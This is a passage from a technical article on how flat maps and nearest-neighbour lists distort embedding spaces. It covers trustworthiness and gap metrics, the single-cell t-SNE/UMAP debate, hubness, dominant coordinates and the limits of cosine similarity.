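Suppose two objects count as neighbours when they are less than $r=1.2$ apart. In a three-dimensional space, one object has six others at distance 1 from it, to its left and right, in front and behind, and above and below. Any two of the six are at least $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ apart, so the central object has six neighbours, and no two of them are neighbours of each other.

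A correct flat map would need six dots that are all closer than $r$ to a central dot but at least $r$ from each other. The value of $r$ can be different on the map, since the map's scale is arbitrary. Lines from the central dot to the six others form angles that add up to 360°, so at least one angle is 60° or less. The two dots on either side of that angle form a triangle with the central dot. At least one of the triangle's other angles must be as large or larger, so the side joining the two outer dots cannot be longer than both of the other sides. Those sides are shorter than $r$, so the two outer dots are also closer than $r$ to each other, and the map wrongly shows them as neighbours.

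On a flat map, five dots can be placed around a central point so that each is closer to the centre than to any of the other four. If they form a regular pentagon, adjacent dots are about 1.18 times as far from each other as from the centre. Three dimensions have room for twelve such dots, and an embedding space with hundreds of dimensions has room for vastly more.

Any drawing of the six objects on a plane contains at least one of two errors. If one object is placed far from the centre, it becomes a missing neighbour, a point that is close in the original space but far away on the map. If all six stay near the centre, at least two unrelated objects end up side by side as false neighbours.

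### How many dimensions a neighbour graph needs

Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, ask how often this problem arises. They represent the data as a graph with a node for each object and an edge between each pair of neighbours. A map $f$ "$\alpha$-preserves" the graph if there is some $r>0$ such that, for every pair of objects $u$ and $v$,

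$$u,v\text{ neighbours}\;\Rightarrow\;\rho(f(u),f(v))<r,\qquad u,v\text{ not neighbours}\;\Rightarrow\;\rho(f(u),f(v))\ge\alpha r$$

where $\rho$ is the distance on the map. With $\alpha=1$, a reader could recover the whole graph by joining all dots closer than $r$. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, the map may place unrelated objects as close as $r/2$, so some of them will look like neighbours. The definition puts no other condition on unrelated objects, which makes it much weaker than a demand to preserve distances.

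Tolerating some overlap makes more room on the map, but the room is still limited. Suppose that an object has $m$ neighbours and that no two of these are neighbours of each other. Their dots lie within $r$ of the central dot and at least $\alpha r$ apart. Discs of radius $\alpha r/2$ around them do not overlap, and all of them fit inside a disc of radius $r+\alpha r/2$. Comparing the areas gives

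$$m\le\left(1+\frac{2}{\alpha}\right)^2$$

which is 25 for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. In $d$ dimensions the exponent is $d$ instead of 2, so the map needs at least $\log m/\log(1+2/\alpha)$ dimensions. The logarithm appears because the available room grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Snoeck and colleagues extend this packing argument to whole graphs. For $n\ge82$, they prove that all but a fraction $2^{-n/5}$ of the possible graphs on $n$ objects need a dimension of at least

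$$\frac{\log n-2\log 2}{2\log(8/\alpha)}$$

In most graphs, any two objects are neighbours or have a neighbour in common, so all the dots must lie within $2r$ of each other. But the largest group of mutual neighbours has at most about $2\sqrt n$ members, so the dots must also spread over at least $\sqrt n/2$ separate places. The theorem covers every space with a distance, including curved ones, so it defines dimension as the smallest whole number $d$ for which $2^d$ balls of half the radius can always cover a ball. By this definition, the plane has dimension 3.

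Because logarithms grow slowly, this formula with $\alpha=1$ exceeds 3 only when $n$ is more than about a million. The result is much stronger for ordinary Euclidean space, where nearly all graphs need at least $n/15-\tfrac14$ dimensions to be preserved exactly. For 10,000 objects, that is about 666 dimensions.

But "nearly all graphs" describes real data poorly. It gives every possible graph the same weight, which is like tossing a coin for each pair of objects to decide whether they are neighbours. In such a graph of 10,000 songs, each song would have about 5,000 neighbours, chosen at random. In a real embedding space, an object has few neighbours, and these are often neighbours of each other.

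Snoeck and colleagues therefore also study graphs that are closer to real ones. If every object has the same small number of neighbours, most graphs still need a dimension that grows almost as fast as $\log n$. If the objects form clusters, the required dimension falls as more members of each cluster are neighbours of each other. When all of them are, the dimension depends on the number of clusters instead of the number of objects, as long as $\alpha$ is at most 1. But apart from the pattern that defines them, these graphs are random too. Some regular structures are easy to draw, such as a chain, a ring, or separate groups of mutual neighbours. The paper leaves open what happens with data near a smooth surface, and what share of the neighbourhoods a flat map can keep when it cannot keep them all.

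The proof by Arora, Hu and Kothari that t-SNE can separate clusters is consistent with the theorem, because a map can keep each cluster together and still scramble the neighbours inside it. The theorem does not give the size of the error on any particular map, so a user has to measure it.

### Trustworthiness and continuity

The error is easier to measure with a fixed number of neighbours $k$ than with a fixed distance $r$. Each object $i$ then has two lists of neighbours, its $k$ nearest objects in the original space and its $k$ nearest dots on the map. The set $U_k(i)$ contains the false neighbours, which appear only in the map's list, and $V_k(i)$ contains the missing neighbours, which appear only in the original list. Both lists have $k$ entries, so the two sets are always the same size.

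A simple count does not distinguish a false neighbour that was nearly a true one from a false neighbour that belongs on the other side of the space. *Trustworthy Dimensionality Reduction* (2024) credits Kaski and colleagues with two measures that do. Let $r(i,j)$ be the rank of $j$ among the neighbours of $i$ in the original space, where the nearest has rank 1, and let $\hat r(i,j)$ be its rank on the map. Each false or missing neighbour counts by how far its rank lies beyond $k$, which gives two totals for the whole map:

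$$F=\sum_i\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}[r(i,j)-k],\qquad M=\sum_i\sum_{j\in V_k(i)}[\hat r(i,j)-k]$$

If $k$ is less than half of $n$, neither total can exceed $W=\tfrac12\,nk(2n-3k-1)$. The two measures are

$$\text{trustworthiness}=1-\frac{F}{W},\qquad\text{continuity}=1-\frac{M}{W}$$

Trustworthiness falls when the map draws distant objects together, and continuity falls when it pulls neighbours apart.

With six objects and $k=2$, $W=\tfrac12\cdot6\cdot2\cdot5=30$. Suppose the map contains only one false neighbour, which has rank 5 in the original space, the farthest possible. It adds $5-2=3$ to $F$, so the trustworthiness is $1-3/30=0.9$. The false neighbour has displaced a true one. If the true neighbour has rank 3 on the map, the continuity is $1-1/30\approx0.97$, and if it has rank 5, the continuity is also 0.9.

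Dividing by $W$ gives the worst possible map a score of 0. In this example, the worst map places the dots with true ranks 4 and 5 nearest to each object, so each object adds $2+3=5$ and the six together add 30. But 0 is a misleading reference point, because scattering the dots of a large collection at random would give an average false neighbour a rank of about $n/2$ and the map a trustworthiness of about 0.5.

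High scores need care as well. Imagine a map of 10,000 objects on which all ten nearest dots of every object are false neighbours, with true ranks that average 60. Its trustworthiness for $k=10$ is

$$1-\frac{2\cdot(60-10)}{2\cdot10{,}000-3\cdot10-1}\approx0.995$$

None of the neighbours on this map is correct, but all of them come from the closest few per cent of the collection. A trustworthiness of 0.995 is therefore good evidence that the map shows the right region, but it does not measure whether the exact neighbours are right. Recall is the better measure for users who need the exact neighbours. It is the share of an object's true neighbours that are also among its nearest dots, which is 0 on this map.

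The result also depends on $k$. *In search of the most efficient and memory-saving visualization* (2023) considers trustworthiness at small $k$ particularly important for interpreting a map, because readers tend to take the closest dots as the most similar objects. Averages also hide differences between regions. *Channel Charting* (2018), which maps the positions of radio users from their signals, computes trustworthiness for each point before averaging. A tool can show these values on the map.

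### Distances, ranks and clusters

Stress measures how well the map preserves all the distances. A common form is

$$\text{stress}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i<j}(d_{ij}-s\,\delta_{ij})^2}{\sum_{i<j}d_{ij}^2}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the original distance, $\delta_{ij}$ is the distance on the map, and $s$ is the scale that gives the lowest result. Without $s$, the value would change whenever someone enlarged the picture. For example, four objects can all be at distance 1 from each other in three dimensions but not on a plane. A map that draws them as the corners of a square has a stress of about 0.17, because the diagonals are too long compared with the sides.

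A less strict measure is the rank correlation between the original distances and the distances on the map. It equals 1 whenever the pairs of objects have the same order from closest to farthest in both, even if the map stretches some distances far more than others.

Neither measure depends much on whether a map preserves neighbours. A collection of 10,000 objects has almost 50 million pairs, and at most 100,000 of these, or 0.2%, join an object to one of its ten nearest neighbours. A map could get all of those pairs wrong and still score well on stress or rank correlation. This is why, when de Bodt and colleagues compared methods, PCA did better on global structure and t-SNE did better on local structure. If a comparison reports only one kind of measure, that choice largely determines which method comes out ahead.

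Steadiness and cohesiveness apply the idea behind trustworthiness and continuity to clusters (Ros, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026, *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*). Steadiness is low when a group on the map is not a group in the original space, and cohesiveness is low when the map breaks up an original group. *Unveiling High-dimensional Backstage* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 133 papers on unreliable maps, recommends measures of this kind for studying clusters.

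A score does not explain what went wrong. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) argues that a stress of 0.2 has no obvious meaning on its own, and that it is unclear whether the $k$ of trustworthiness should match the perplexity of t-SNE. It proposes checking the similarities that t-SNE or UMAP computes before placing any dots. The check requires labels for the groups the user expects to see. An object's precision is the share of its similarity that goes to objects with the same label, and its recall is based on how many of the objects with that label it is connected to. If both are low, the layout is unlikely to show the expected clusters, because the similarities already lack the information. If both are high but the clusters do not appear, the layout is the problem. Raising the number of neighbours tends to increase recall and reduce precision, so the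 two need to be read together.

### Gaps between the dots

All of these measures are about objects, but people who look at a map also notice the empty space. Ros and colleagues scattered 2,000 points at random on a flat sheet tilted in three dimensions. PCA reproduced the sheet perfectly. t-SNE, with a perplexity of 30, broke it into clumps separated by gaps, yet stress and trustworthiness barely differed between the two maps. Each point had moved only a little, but together these moves created a pattern that was not in the data.

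Their Gap Index measures such errors directly. It divides the map into triangles with dots at their corners and no dots inside. For each triangle $t$, let $a_t$ be its share of the total area on the map. The same three objects also form a triangle in the original space, and $b_t$ is that triangle's share of the total there. The deformation of the triangle is

$$D_t=\frac{a_t-b_t}{\max(a_t,b_t)}$$

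If a triangle fills 40% of the map but only 10% of the original area, its deformation is $0.3/0.4=0.75$. Positive values mean that the map has stretched the gap, and negative values mean that it has compressed it. The index is an average of the absolute values that gives large triangles more weight, and it simplifies to

$$\text{Gap Index}=\frac{\sum_t|a_t-b_t|}{\sum_t\max(a_t,b_t)}$$

A value of 0 means that every gap has the right share of the area.

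In a harder test, Ros and colleagues mapped 5,000 random points from a 200-dimensional ball with multidimensional scaling. They then chose 50 dots as anchors and moved the others a fifth of the way towards their correct distances from these anchors. Conspicuous gaps opened on the map. The Gap Index rose from 0.444 to 0.745, while stress, trustworthiness and continuity hardly changed. Computing the index for 250,000 points took under ten seconds on a laptop, while the other measures ran out of memory at that size.

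The index compares only shares of the area, so a map that squashed the flat sheet to half its width would still have a perfect score of 0. A more serious problem for embeddings is that distances in many dimensions tend to be similar, so all the original triangles may have about the same area. Ros and colleagues warn that the index may then mostly reflect how densely the dots are packed on the map, and they suggest trying another measure of distance in such cases.

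### Objects that belong in two places

Some errors arise because a map gives each object only one dot. *When One Point Is Not Enough* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2026) uses the word "jaguar" as an example. The word is close to the names of big cats and to makes of luxury cars, but the two groups are far apart. A map must place "jaguar" with one group, with the other, or between them. Trustworthiness and continuity may be low for such a word, but they cannot distinguish a poor layout from a word that has no single correct position.

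Van der Hoorn and colleagues solve this by drawing the object more than once. They start with a neighbour graph such as UMAP's and remove the edges that contribute little to its overall structure. For each object, they take everything within two steps of it on the graph, delete the object itself, and check whether the rest falls into separate pieces. If it does, the object was the only local link between them, so they replace it with one copy for each piece and compute a new layout. They ignore pieces that contain a single object or are only weakly connected, for example with less than 5% of the strongest connection's strength.

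One test of splitting, which lets an item appear in more than one place on a map, used 5,000 photographs of house numbers, represented by the activations of a neural network trained to recognize the digits. The network had mistaken one image of a 1 for a 7. An ordinary UMAP map placed the image only among the sevens, with no sign that it resembled any other digit. Splitting added a second copy among the ones. On a map of 675 research papers, a paper about predicting toxicity with logic programming gained a second copy among papers on medical records.

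The copies depend on the distance measure and the settings. In a set of handwritten digits, the method linked an 8 to other 8s and to three 1s, because it compared pixels rather than the shapes a person would see. In a test on the house numbers, larger neighbourhoods mostly led to fewer splits, since more edges joined the pieces by other routes. For a map of mouse cells, the researchers had to raise the threshold for weak connections from 5% to 10% because one copy had ended up on its own. A split map also has more dots than objects, so a reader can't judge the size of a group by counting its dots.

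### Are the maps good enough for exploration?

The sharpest dispute about these losses comes from biology, where researchers use t-SNE and UMAP to map cells by the activity of their genes. The data are measurements rather than learned embeddings, but the methods and their errors are the same. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that flat maps distort the data so much that they are "counter-productive for exploratory, biological analyses".

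One study compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the original gene space with its 30 nearest neighbours on the flat map. The average Jaccard distance, the fraction of cells in either list that are not in both, was consistently above 0.7. At 0.7, two lists of 30 share about 14 cells. Part of this loss occurred before the flat map was made, when the standard procedure reduced the data to 50 principal components. But the maps also differed from that 50-dimensional space, with average distances above 0.8, the value at which two lists share ten cells. When whole cell types were ranked from nearest to farthest, the order on the map had a correlation of at most 0.4 with the order in the gene space.

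They also found millions of small groups of roughly equidistant cells. The cells were close together in some groups and far apart in others, but UMAP scattered both kinds in the same way. To show that such errors are unavoidable, they state that preserving the distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. This overstates the theory. The number equals $8\ln(10{,}000)/0.2^2$, and formulas of this type give a number of dimensions that is always enough. Some datasets do need a number that grows in the same way, but others need far fewer. Cells already reduced to 50 principal components fit into 50 dimensions without further error.

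Their practical examples are more persuasive. They used two programs to combine two sets of pancreas cells, and both mixed the sets about equally well in the original space. On the UMAP maps, one result looked well mixed and the other did not, so a biologist who relied on the maps would have preferred one program for no good reason. In another test, changing the number of neighbours altered the direction in which cells appeared to be developing.

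Finally, Chari and Pachter wrote a program called Picasso that arranges cells in any chosen outline, including an elephant, while trying to preserve the distances between them. On two measures of distance, the elephant-shaped map did at least as well as t-SNE and UMAP. They conclude that the shapes on ordinary maps are arbitrary too.

In *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) answer only the argument about the elephant. They reproduced its results on the same three datasets and added four other measures.

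| Measure | What it compares | Best maps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between types | Distances between the centres of cell types, in gene space and on the map | PCA |
| Correlation within types | Spread of each cell type, in gene space and on the map | PCA |
| Neighbour recall | Each cell's ten nearest neighbours, in gene space and on the map | t-SNE and UMAP |
| Neighbour accuracy | Cell types of nearby dots | t-SNE and UMAP |
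| Silhouette score | Compactness and separation of cell types on the map | t-SNE and UMAP |
| Adjusted mutual information | Clusters found on the map and known cell types | t-SNE and UMAP |

Neighbour accuracy was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP but below 62% for PCA and the elephant. Recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 5% for the other two. The elephant therefore matched the ordinary maps only on measures of distance, which t-SNE and UMAP are not designed to preserve.

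These results are consistent with the poor overlap that Chari and Pachter found. No method in the reply reached a recall of 40%, so most of the ten nearest dots were false neighbours even on the best maps. But these false neighbours were usually cells of the same type. If a cell type has a thousand members, a map can get every neighbour wrong and still put each cell in the right group, much like the map with a trustworthiness of 0.995.

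The two papers differ on whether the map makes cell types harder to recognize. Chari and Pachter predicted each cell's label from its 50 nearest neighbours and found that the flat maps always did worse than spaces with more dimensions. Lause and colleagues found that t-SNE and UMAP did at least as well as the gene space. The tests are hard to compare because Lause and colleagues used other datasets and fewer neighbours, and some of Chari and Pachter's labels were drug treatments instead of cell types.

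The labels are also a problem, because in the datasets that Lause and colleagues used, they came from earlier clustering. Chari and Pachter had pointed out that common software uses the same neighbour graph for clustering and for drawing the map, so agreement between the two is partly built in. Lause and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may not match the true biology, and they repeated the comparison on simulated cells with known types. t-SNE and UMAP again separated the types, while PCA and the elephant did not. This shows that the maps can display real groups, but not that every island on a map is a real group, since all the simulated types were real by design.

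Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should use them for quantitative analysis, but they disagree about using them for exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses, which researchers should then test on the original data. Chari and Pachter had already objected that the user cannot know which features to test, because a striking pattern may come from the data or from the method. A user who adjusts the settings until the map looks right may also find only what they expected. Chari and Pachter prefer separate analyses for separate questions, such as measuring directly how well two sets of cells mix.

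Chari and Pachter do not seem to have answered the reply in print, but others have continued the argument. An abstract for the Lorne Genome Conference (2025) reports that, on data collected over time, UMAP preserved large-scale trends such as cell development well. *EmbedOR* (2025), which introduces a competing method, found that t-SNE and especially UMAP broke a continuous path of developing human brain cells into fragments. Both findings could be right, since a map can keep the stages in roughly the right order and still put gaps between them. *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still describes the methods as controversial.

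De Bodt and colleagues side with the defenders, although their review is not neutral, since its 21 authors include Kobak and UMAP co-inventor McInnes. They compare maps to microscopes and give examples from their own work, such as unexpected clusters of retracted papers in a collection of abstracts. They also observe that clustering attracts less criticism even though it forces every object into one of several separate groups, which may be a greater distortion. Their examples show that maps can lead to discoveries, but not how many false leads came with them. Neither Chari and Pachter nor Lause and colleagues counted how many ideas drawn from a map hold up when checked against the original data.

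## How a neighbour list is made and when it misleads

Lause and colleagues want researchers to check the ideas they get from a map against the original data, and a list of nearest neighbours is often the easiest check to run. But the list depends on several choices, so two tools can give different neighbours for the same object in the same model.

### From vectors to a list

A tool first needs one vector per object. An embedding model supplies it directly, while someone studying a hidden layer has to pick the layer and usually averages the token vectors. The tool may then centre the vectors, as PCA does, or normalise them to length 1.

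The next choice is the distance measure, which can change the order of the list. Suppose a user picks the object at $(1,0)$, and the collection also contains $(10,1)$ and $(1,1)$. Cosine similarity ranks $(10,1)$ first, at 0.995 against 0.71. Euclidean distance ranks $(1,1)$ first, at 1 against 9.06, because it takes length into account and $(10,1)$ is about ten times as long as $(1,0)$. Ignoring length, as cosine similarity does, may be sensible if length only reflects how often an item occurred in the training data. If the tool normalises the vectors first, both measures rank $(10,1)$ first.

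Centring can reverse the answer again. The average of the three points is about $(4,\,0.67)$. After the tool subtracts it, the cosine similarity of the first object to $(10,1)$ falls from 0.995 to −0.99, and its similarity to $(1,1)$ rises from 0.71 to 0.95. Centring changes these similarities because it moves the origin from which the angles are measured, but it leaves Euclidean distances unchanged.

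The tool then finds the $k$ closest objects and lists them in order of distance. In the Embedding Projector of Smilkov and colleagues, clicking a dot opens a list of its neighbours with their distances. The distances matter because even an object that resembles nothing else in the collection has a nearest neighbour.

A similarity score is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, the median cosine similarity between two papers was 0.833, so a neighbour at 0.85 is hardly closer than a paper picked at random. For the older word model GloVe, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) reports an average of 0.192 between random vectors, so 0.85 would be a close match there. A tool could easily show the typical similarity of random pairs beside the list.

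### Exact and approximate search

An exact search computes the distance from the chosen object to every other object. For the 196,630 wine reviews in the Embedding Atlas example, each represented by 768 numbers, that would take about 151 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Finding the neighbours of every review takes much more computation, because there are about 19 billion pairs.

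Approximate search saves time by skipping most comparisons. One common method divides the collection into cells, each with a centre, and searches only the cells whose centres are closest to the chosen object. Suppose a million embeddings are divided equally among 1,000 cells and the program searches ten of them. It makes 1,000 comparisons with the centres and 10,000 with the members, instead of a million. Another method links each object to some of its neighbours in advance. The search then follows the links towards the chosen object and stops when no link leads closer.

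Either method can miss a true neighbour, for example one just across the border in a cell the program did not search. Recall again measures this error, here as the share of the true $k$ nearest neighbours that the search returns. If it finds nine of the true ten, recall is 0.9, and a more distant object takes the place of the missing one. Searching 50 cells instead of ten would raise recall but take 51,000 comparisons instead of 11,000.

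A neighbour list doesn't show whether a neighbour is missing. To estimate recall, a user can run an exact search for a few hundred random objects and compare the results with the original lists. Average recall may be high even if a few lists are very poor, so when someone clicks on a single object, an exact search is better if the collection is small enough.

### How many neighbours to show

The right $k$ depends on how many kinds of neighbour an object has. Take "jaguar" again, in a model that gives each word one embedding. Suppose its 15 closest words are big cats, the next 12 are makes of car, and the rest are other animals and vehicles in no clear order. With $k=10$, the user sees only cats and may conclude that the model never learned about the car. With $k=27$, both meanings appear. With $k=200$, both are still there, but the user has to pick them out from a long list of loosely related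 words.

No single $k$ suits every object, because a rare word may have only three close neighbours and a common one may have hundreds. A sudden jump in the distances can show where a group ends. Grouping the neighbours by their similarity to each other can separate the meanings in a long list, but it adds more settings to choose.

Software can use larger neighbourhoods than people can read. *Emblaze* (Sivaraman, Wu and Perer, 2022), a tool for comparing embedding spaces, uses 100 neighbours by default ($k = 100$) because it mostly counts the neighbours that change from one space to another.

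### Hubs and objects that never appear

Some objects appear in far more lists than others. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, write $N_k(x)$ for the number of lists that include an object $x$. A collection of $n$ objects has $n$ lists with $k$ places each, so the average of $N_k$ is always $k$. An object with a much higher count is called a hub.

One study drew 10,000 random points from a Gaussian distribution, listed each point's five nearest neighbours, and counted how many lists each point appeared in. In three dimensions, the counts were spread fairly evenly around 5, with a skewness of 0.12 (a symmetrical distribution has 0). In 100 dimensions, the skewness was 19.2 because a few points had extremely high counts. Real data showed the same tendency less strongly. Across 50 datasets, the rank correlation between the number of dimensions and the skewness was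 0.62.

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain the Gaussian case with Pythagoras' theorem. In many dimensions, two independent points are almost at right angles as seen from the centre, so

$$\|x-y\|^2\approx\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2$$

A point $y$ that lies a little closer to the centre than the others is therefore closer to nearly every $x$. Bergam and colleagues used a single point to make two clusters disappear from a t-SNE map, and that point was an extreme hub of this kind because it lay at the average of all the others. More generally, hubs form where the density of the data rises in some direction, because neighbours tend to lie on the denser side, and collecting more objects does not remove these hubs.

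Salvy and colleagues also measured hubs in the embeddings of newer models. They compared how often the 1% of objects listed most often and the average object appear in lists of five neighbours. Without hubs, this ratio would be slightly above 2, and fewer than 1% of objects would appear in no list. For ImageNet photographs, the ratio was 4.4 with the image model DINOv2, and 10% of photographs appeared in no list. With its successor, DINOv3, the ratio was 8.0 and the share was 20%. For music represented by the audio model CLAP, the figures were 4.9 and 9%.

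Someone who explores a collection by clicking from neighbour to neighbour will keep arriving at the hubs and will never reach the objects that are in no list. The numbers are for images and sound, so they don't show how large the problem is in current text models, although *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) cites several studies that found hubs in word and text embeddings. It also notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether hubs are always harmful. A very typical photograph of a dog may belong in many lists, so a hub is clearly a fault only when it has little in common with the objects that list it.

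One remedy is to rescale the distances. Let $\mu_i$ be the average distance from object $i$ to its $K$ nearest neighbours, and let $\bar\mu$ be the average of all the $\mu_i$. The new distance is

$$d'_{ij}=d_{ij}\,\frac{\bar\mu}{\sqrt{\mu_i\,\mu_j}}$$

Suppose two candidates are both at distance 10 from the chosen object. The first has close neighbours of its own ($\mu=4$) and the second does not ($\mu=9$). Leaving out the factors they share, their new distances are $10/\sqrt4=5$ and $10/\sqrt9\approx3.3$, so the second moves ahead. The formula asks whether the distance is short by each object's own standards. Repeating the calculation on the new distances strengthens the effect. Salvy and colleagues compared several remedies, with these average results:

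| Treatment | Frequency of the top 1%, relative to the average | Objects in no list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Scaling all vectors to length 1 | 6.0 | 12% |
| Rescaling distances once | 3.1 | 3% |
| Rescaling distances repeatedly | 1.7 | 0% |

Normalising the vectors thus removes only part of the problem. Rescaling the distances works much better, but the program has to find the neighbours of every object before it can show one list. Repeating the rescaling also makes all the $\mu_i$ equal, so the new distances no longer show which objects lie in dense regions. Fewer hubs do not guarantee more sensible neighbours, although Salvy and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which rescaling consistently made an object's class easier to predict from its neighbours.

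A simpler remedy is to keep only mutual neighbours, pairs in which each object is on the other's list. This removes most of a hub's appearances, since the hub's own list has only $k$ places. But an object that appears on no other list cannot have a mutual neighbour, so at least a fifth of the lists of five for the DINOv3 photographs would be empty. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubs do not arise when a list contains everything within a fixed distance instead of the $k$ closest objects. An isolated object may then have no neighbours, though, and one in a dense region may have thousands.

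### When a few coordinates decide the order

Each coordinate adds one term to the cosine similarity, so a coordinate with much larger values than the others can outweigh all the rest. Suppose $x$ has the value 10 in one coordinate and 1 in eight others. Object $a$ also has 10 in the first coordinate but −1 in the other eight, and object $b$ has 1 in all nine. Cosine similarity ranks $a$ nearer to $x$, at 0.85 against 0.58, although $a$ has the opposite sign in eight of the nine coordinates. Euclidean distance also ranks $a$ nearer, at 5.7 against 9, because squaring gives more weight to the large difference between $x$ and $b$ in the first coordinate. Manhattan distance, which adds the absolute differences without squaring them, ranks $b$ nearer, at 9 against 16.

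In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found this situation in the language models BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. They took 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and calculated how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed to the average similarity. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate contributed at least 99%, whereas the largest contribution in word2vec was 3%.

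If a coordinate had the same large value for every token, it would raise all the similarities but leave their order much the same, so a high average similarity does not by itself spoil a neighbour list. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore also compared the similarities before and after removing the coordinate. The squared correlation was 0.998 for word2vec, but only 0.028 for the last layer of XLNet and 0.046 for layer 11 of BERT, so in those two layers one coordinate had largely decided which tokens looked alike.

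These coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so a neighbour list from such a layer may group tokens by position instead of meaning. But setting the coordinates to zero in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet hardly changed the words those models predicted.

Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested whether the problem persists in models that people use for search, comparing 19 similarity measures across 19 models and seven collections of sentence pairs with known answers. In the ten models where no coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, the best alternative to cosine similarity improved rank correlation with the right answers by an average of only 0.001. In the other nine, the improvement was 0.055, and the best measures were those that compare the order of the coordinates or, like Manhattan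 distance, do not square the differences. The worst case was GPT-2, where one coordinate held 41% of the variance and two random sentences had an average similarity of 0.996.

Most of the models trained to produce embeddings had no dominant coordinates. The exception was E5-Mistral, which had them despite being trained with cosine similarity, so a user can't rely on the type of training and should measure the variance directly. None of the 19 models is as recent as EmbeddingGemma 2. They were also tested on scoring given pairs of sentences, which is not quite the same as finding the ten nearest objects in a large collection.

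Several remedies change the vectors instead of the distance:

- Centring removes a large value that all objects share. In Timkey and van Schijndel's tests, it brought the similarities of words closer to human ratings in most cases, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates also varied a great deal.
- Standardising also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. It was the most successful method in the same tests, and failed to help only in the early layers of BERT. But it gives a coordinate that contains mostly noise the same weight as a useful one.
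- Removing the principal components with the most variance can delete useful information. When Parupudi removed ten, cosine similarity's average score rose from 0.324 to 0.417 in the nine models with dominant coordinates and fell by 0.014 in the other ten. Removing ten random directions had little effect on how far the alternatives led in the nine models, so the gain did not come simply from having fewer dimensions.
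- Whitening rescales all directions, not only the coordinates, until they have equal variance. It has the same weakness as standardising, and needs enough objects to estimate how every pair of coordinates varies together.

All four corrections depend on the collection. If the user adds a thousand new objects and recalculates, the old objects may change order in each other's neighbour lists. The corrections are also designed to lower similarity scores, so low scores are not evidence that the neighbours make more sense. After centring, removing one component and standardising, the median similarity in *Beyond coauthorship* fell from 0.833 to −0.010. Whitening brought the average similarity for all seven models in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* to 0.04 or less.

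Another option is to leave the vectors unchanged and show neighbour lists for several distances side by side. This only helps if the distances can give different rankings. Parupudi found that cosine similarity, the angle itself and the correlation between coordinates ordered pairs almost identically, so three matching lists from these measures count as one piece of evidence. Showing cosine similarity beside Manhattan distance is more informative. However, the user has more to read, and when the lists differ, they still have to look at the objects to decide which list is better.

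### Cosine similarity and the training objective

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised a more basic objection using simple recommender models, in which the dot product of a user's embedding and an item's embedding predicts whether the user will like the item. If two items have the embeddings $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, their cosine similarity is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 10 leaves all the predictions unchanged, but the items become $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, with a similarity of 0.98. Rescaling the second coordinate in the same way instead would give −0.98.

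Whether training fixes the scale depends on its regularisation, a penalty that discourages large values. Let $X$ be the table of users and items, let the rows of $B$ be the item embeddings, and let the rows of $XA$ be the user embeddings. Steck and colleagues compare two objectives:

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\|AB^\top\|^2$$

$$\|X-XAB^\top\|^2+\lambda\big(\|XA\|^2+\|B\|^2\big)$$

The first objective penalises only the product $AB^\top$, which does not change when a coordinate grows in one matrix and shrinks by the same factor in the other, so any such rescaling is an equally good solution. When the embeddings have as many dimensions as there are items, one of these solutions gives every pair of different items a similarity of 0. The second objective penalises the user and item embeddings separately, which fixes the scale. This makes the similarities unique, but not necessarily the most meaningful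 ones. In a simulation with 1,000 items in five groups, different permitted scales produced very different patterns of similarity from the same data.

The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks but did not test any. Bouhsine (2026) replies in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepting the result but blaming the training rather than the measure. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, stretching a coordinate would normally break that rule, so the scale is no longer arbitrary. Normalising after training does not help, because cosine similarity already ignores length and the stretching has changed the angles.

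Bouhsine's proof overlooks some special cases. The items $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ both have length 1. Multiplying the first coordinate by $\sqrt{1.5}$ and the second by $\sqrt{0.5}$ keeps both lengths at 1 but raises the items' similarity from 0 to 0.5. With many varied items, however, no such rescaling keeps all the lengths at 1, so the argument holds in practice. The two sides also disagree less than the reply's title suggests. Steck and colleagues wrote that cosine similarity was not the underlying cause, and they recommended training with it as one solution. Gemini Embedding 2 is trained this way. The objection is more serious for older recommender models and for hidden layers, where training never used cosine similarity.

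Word frequency can also affect cosine similarity. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) examined 2,710 pairs of word uses with the same meaning. Cosine similarity was about 0.01 lower for each doubling of a word's frequency, after controlling for the number of senses and some other properties. That is a difference of about 0.1 between a word and another a thousand times as common. A fixed similarity threshold would therefore tend to give common words fewer neighbours than they should have.

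### Neighbours that change when the model is retrained

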